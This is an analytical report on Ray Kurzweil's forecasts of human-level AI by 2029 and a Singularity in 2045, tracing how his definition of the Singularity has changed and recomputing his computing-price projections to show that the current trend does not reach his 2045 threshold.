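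Measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, help explain the group's confidence. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026) put this figure at up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025, with a doubling every 3.6 months. If that pace held, the figure would reach a working month in 2027 and a working year of 2,000 hours in the autumn of 2028. But METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and the 27-hour figure comes from ones with checkable answers, while plenty of human work does not involve software or have checkable answers.

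The Forecasting Research Institute's "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" gives much later dates, which assume that the milestone arrives this century. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The institute polled its panel in April and May 2026, before some of the year's biggest advances. The economist John Quiggin, who reviewed Kurzweil's book in 2005, is even more sceptical. In *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), he compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always said to be 20 years away.

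The 2029 and 2050 dates differ partly because people mean different things by "human-level." A program could pass for a person through two hours of conversation and still be a worse accountant than the best tenth of accountants, and the institute's milestone requires it to beat the best tenth in every such occupation. According to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), an announcement from CHIA, an AI research centre at Cambridge, the field largely abandoned the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago. Kurzweil could therefore win his bet in 2029 on a test that few researchers still use to decide whether a machine has reached human level.

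## How has Kurzweil restated 2045, and does his calculation still give it?

Kurzweil has named 2045 as the year of the Singularity for more than twenty years, but he has changed what he expects to happen by then. In 2005 he compared the machine intelligence created in one year with all human intelligence. He now talks about how far a person's mind will expand once it is joined to AI. In his 2024 book he cites the 2005 book for the date, although the growth figures in the newer book no longer produce it.

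### The restatements since 2005

When AI researchers met in Boston in 2006 to mark their field's fiftieth anniversary, Kurzweil told them to expect human-level AI before the end of the 2020s and the Singularity about 15 years later. "There were polite snickers," the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati recalled in a New York Times profile that the NZ Herald republished in 2024.

In Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, an interview recorded in April 2009, Kurzweil said that by 2045 people would have expanded "the intelligence of our human machine civilization a billion fold". The statement appeared again in IEET's *Ray Kurzweil on the Coming Singularity* (2011). Kurzweil kept the factor of a billion from the 2005 book and still described civilisation as a whole, but he now counted people and machines together instead of machines alone.

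By 2017, Kurzweil was saying that humans would "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with the intelligence they had created (Galeon and Reedy, 2017, *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*). "Our" could mean humanity's intelligence or each person's.

His later statements are clearer about this and give a smaller number. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*, a 2022 interview, he expected people to multiply their intelligence "many millions fold" by 2045. He explained that the neocortex, the outer part of the brain where he locates thinking, has about 300 million modules, and that people would multiply this by ten, then a thousand, then a million. *The Singularity Is Nearer* defines the Singularity as the event in which people merge with AI and gain millions of times the computing power of their biological brains. MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces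 his optimism in tech progress* (2025) reports that he told an MIT audience in October 2025 that by 2045 people would have "fully merged with AI" and their intelligence would expand "a millionfold".

The multiple has therefore shrunk from a billion to millions, and to one million in the 2025 lecture. Kurzweil does not explain the change in any of these statements.

Kurzweil has held to 2045 more firmly than to 2029. In 2024 he told the radio programme Science Friday that a machine would probably pass the Turing test before 2029, but when the host asked about 2045, he answered, "I'm sticking with that prediction." According to TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he kept both dates again in January 2026, while allowing that people might accept AI as human-level in "Maybe 2027, 2028". In his latest published remarks on merging with AI, in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?*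 (2026), he said that human thinking would "expand exponentially" but gave no date.

It is odd that only one of the dates is flexible. In Kurzweil's theory each advance speeds up the next, so human-level AI in 2027 ought to bring the Singularity forward too. The Singularity's date could stay the same if something other than AI were holding it up, such as the technology for connecting brains to computers, but he did not say this in any of these interviews.

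Kurzweil's associates have added their own definitions. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, wrote in Metatrends' *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future* that Kurzweil's Singularity is the point where AI surpasses all human intelligence combined and starts to improve itself. That threshold is far lower than the billionfold one, and close to one that Kurzweil rejected in 2005 as too early.

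### Computing on sale and computing in the mind

The 2005 threshold and the newer one measure different things. In the 2005 calculation, the world buys 10^35 cps of new computing in one year. The newer threshold, a million times his figure for one brain, is 10^22 cps, ten trillion times less. Even if ten billion people each had that much, the total would be a thousandth of the 2005 figure.

The world could also reach one threshold without the other. Data centres could hold a billion times humanity's computing power while every human brain stayed as it is. Or one rich person could have a mind a million times larger while the world's computers fell far short of the 2005 threshold.

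The newer threshold depends on a working link between brains and computers, which Kurzweil expects in the 2030s. In the MIT lecture, he said that molecule-sized robots would enter the brain through its capillaries and connect it to the cloud. He told Fridman that the robots would need little intelligence because they would only relay signals. They would connect to the top level of the neocortex, which he pictures as a pyramid with a fairly small top.

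Existing interfaces are much more limited. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, first implanted its 1,024-electrode device in a person in January 2024, and roughly twenty people had joined its trials by early 2026. Other research implants have turned the attempted speech of paralysed people into text at 60 to 80 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. These devices help people express their thoughts but don't increase their capacity to think. Kurzweil said in 2022 that Neuralink "doesn't have the bandwidth that we need". According to Fortune, he also advises Subsense, a company that develops brain–computer interfaces, so he has a professional interest in the field.

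His own figures make the 2030s look early. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that a brain implant was then the size of a pea and would be the size of a blood cell within 25 years, because technology shrinks a hundredfold in volume every decade. But a pea has at least two billion times the volume of a red blood cell. At that rate, shrinking the implant that much would take more than 45 years, until the mid-2050s. Engineers may well find a faster way to shrink implants, and a useful interface might not need such small parts. Still, he has long-term data on the price of computing and nothing comparable for brain interfaces.

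### The 2005 calculation with the 2024 figures

Kurzweil still bases 2045 on the price of computing. In his interview for the New York Times profile, he held up a graph of the computing power a dollar could buy over the past 85 years and said it showed why the Singularity was only 20 years away. The projections below use his newer figures to check this claim, but the arithmetic is this report's, not Kurzweil's.

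In the 2024 book, Kurzweil writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation, and that price-performance doubles about every sixteen months. The two figures agree, since 11,200 is between thirteen and fourteen doublings, which take 18 years at that pace. But the formula he published in 2001 implies growth of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023. The actual improvement was about a twentieth of that.

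The shortfall occurred because growth sped up much less than he expected. Under his formula, the doubling time would have fallen to eleven months by 2023. He now describes the trend as a straight line on a logarithmic graph, which means a constant doubling time. He told Science Friday that computing had made "the same shift in exponential terms every year for 81 years". At a constant doubling time, his calculation does not reach its threshold anywhere near 2045.

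The book's figures show some acceleration. Kurzweil writes that a dollar buys about 1.6 trillion times as much computing as in 1959. Together with the figure for 2005, this implies an average doubling time of about twenty months from 1959 to 2005 and about sixteen months since. He also writes that in the early 2020s the world entered the "sharply steepening part of the exponential curve". An exponential has no such part, because it grows by the same percentage every year, and where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the graph.

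Kurzweil's 2009 forecast shows how much he relied on faster growth. He told the Computer History Museum that computing per dollar had improved a billionfold since he was a student at MIT and would do so again in the next 25 years. The earlier improvement had taken roughly forty years, which also works out to about sixteen months per doubling. Repeating it in 25 years would require a doubling every ten months. At sixteen months per doubling, computing per dollar would improve about 440,000-fold in 25 years.

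The projection also requires the amount of computing that $1,000 bought in 2023. The book's comparison with 1959 gives a good estimate. Kurzweil uses the PDP-1, a 1959 machine that performed about 100,000 operations per second and cost about $120,000, or roughly $1.25 million in 2023 money. At that price, $1,000 bought about 80 operations per second in 1959. Multiplying by 1.6 trillion gives about 1.3 × 10^14 cps for 2023.

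That is about an eightieth of the level he had expected for 2019, four years earlier. In 2009 he predicted that $1,000 would buy 10^16 cps by then, even with conventional silicon chips. If the amount doubles every sixteen months, $1,000 will buy 10^16 cps in about 2031.

If the same pace continued for the 22 years to 2045, price-performance would double sixteen and a half times, growing by a factor of about 90,000. By then, $1,000 would buy about 1.2 × 10^19 cps. The 2005 calculation requires 10^26 cps, more than eight million times as much. Kurzweil's threshold is a billion times the computing power of all human brains, but a trillion dollars a year would buy only about 120 times that power.

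The table compares the dates from his 2001 formula with those from a steady sixteen-month doubling. Both columns assume spending of $1 trillion a year and 10^16 cps per brain.

| New computing each year, compared with all human brains | Year by the 2001 formula | Year at a sixteen-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2026 | 2036 |
| A thousand times | 2034 | 2049 |
| A million times | 2042 | 2062 |
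| A billion times | 2049 | 2076 |

The path he described in 2005 was even steeper. It required a billionfold improvement in about thirteen years, from the early 2030s to the mid-2040s, which means a doubling every five months. Even his formula doesn't reach that rate before 2045.

### Is the Singularity on schedule?

In the 2024 book, Kurzweil follows the 11,200-fold figure with the claim that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". The New Republic's review of the book, *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, largely accepts this, describing the trend as intact and finding that many of his long-range claims about computing power "have landed on dimes". That is fair to his general claim that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper as the technology changed, but too generous to the curve behind 2045, which predicted twenty times as much growth over 18 years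 as actually occurred.

Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who writes about exaggerated claims for AI, objected in the New York Times profile that long-term trends like Kurzweil's do not always continue as people expect. But even if the present trend continues unchanged, the calculation does not give 2045. The trend would have to become much steeper for it to do so.

By the lowest of Kurzweil's 2005 estimates, 10^14 cps, $1,000 of computing did match one brain in 2023, as his 2001 formula predicted. However, he used 10^16 in the calculation, and the lower figure helps much less with the billionfold threshold. It reduces the eight-millionfold gap by a factor of a hundred, which moves the date from 2076 to 2067.

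More spending would bring the date forward by a similar amount. If the world spent $10 trillion a year on computing, ten times what Kurzweil assumed, it would reach the threshold between four and five years sooner. Spending the world's entire economic output, a little over $100 trillion a year, would bring it forward by about nine years. Kurzweil told Fridman that the computing used to train the largest AI models was doubling every six months and acknowledged that part of this came from greater investment. Investment can't keep growing that fast for long. If training runs kept growing at that rate while computing got cheaper only every sixteen months, a run that cost $100 million in 2023 would cost about $19 quadrillion in 2045.

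Better algorithms could make a much bigger difference. Kurzweil argued in the same interview that gains in software multiply gains in hardware. In 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power language models need to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. Counting these gains as extra hardware would bring the billionfold threshold forward to about 2041, slightly before his date.

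It is doubtful, though, that the gains can continue that long or that they belong in this calculation. Halving the computing needed every eight months from 2023 to 2045 would cut it by a factor of more than eight billion. If a program could match a brain using 10^16 cps in 2023, its successor in 2045 would need only about a million cps, the speed of a dozen PDP-1s. The programs of 2012 were probably very inefficient and so had plenty of room for improvement, but nobody knows how much remains. Kurzweil also set his threshold by comparing raw computing power with an estimate of what a brain needs, so including better software changes the test.

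Kurzweil also expects AI to speed up its own development. In a passage that The New Republic quotes, he writes that taking humans out of the process "will unlock stunning rates of progress". This could restore the acceleration that his formula assumed. If AI took over in 2029, and price-performance had doubled every sixteen months until then, it would have to double every five and a half months after that to reach the threshold by 2045. AI can design chips and write software faster than people, but computing will get cheaper at that rate only if the construction of factories and power stations keeps up.

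The review also describes energy as an obstacle, but its figures are wrong. It forecast that computing would use a fifth of the world's electricity by 2026. According to Enlit World's "AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds" (April 2026), data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, less than 2% of the world's electricity.

### The cost of a millionfold mind

Kurzweil's newer measure fits his newer figures much better. He writes in the 2024 book that when people first connect their brains to the cloud, the artificial part of their minds will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and that this ratio will grow to many millions by 2045. Going from a thousand to a million takes ten doublings, or about thirteen years at sixteen months each, so someone who started with a thousandfold extension in 2032 would reach a millionfold one in 2045.

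The computing might even be affordable. At the price projected for 2045, a million times the capacity of one brain would cost about $840,000 if a brain needs 10^16 calculations per second, or $8,400 if it needs 10^14. Providing that much for ten billion people would cost $84 trillion even at the lower estimate, which is most of the world's annual economic output. A millionfold extension by 2045 is therefore plausible as a forecast of computer prices, at least for people who can pay, but they would still need a way to connect the computers to their brains.
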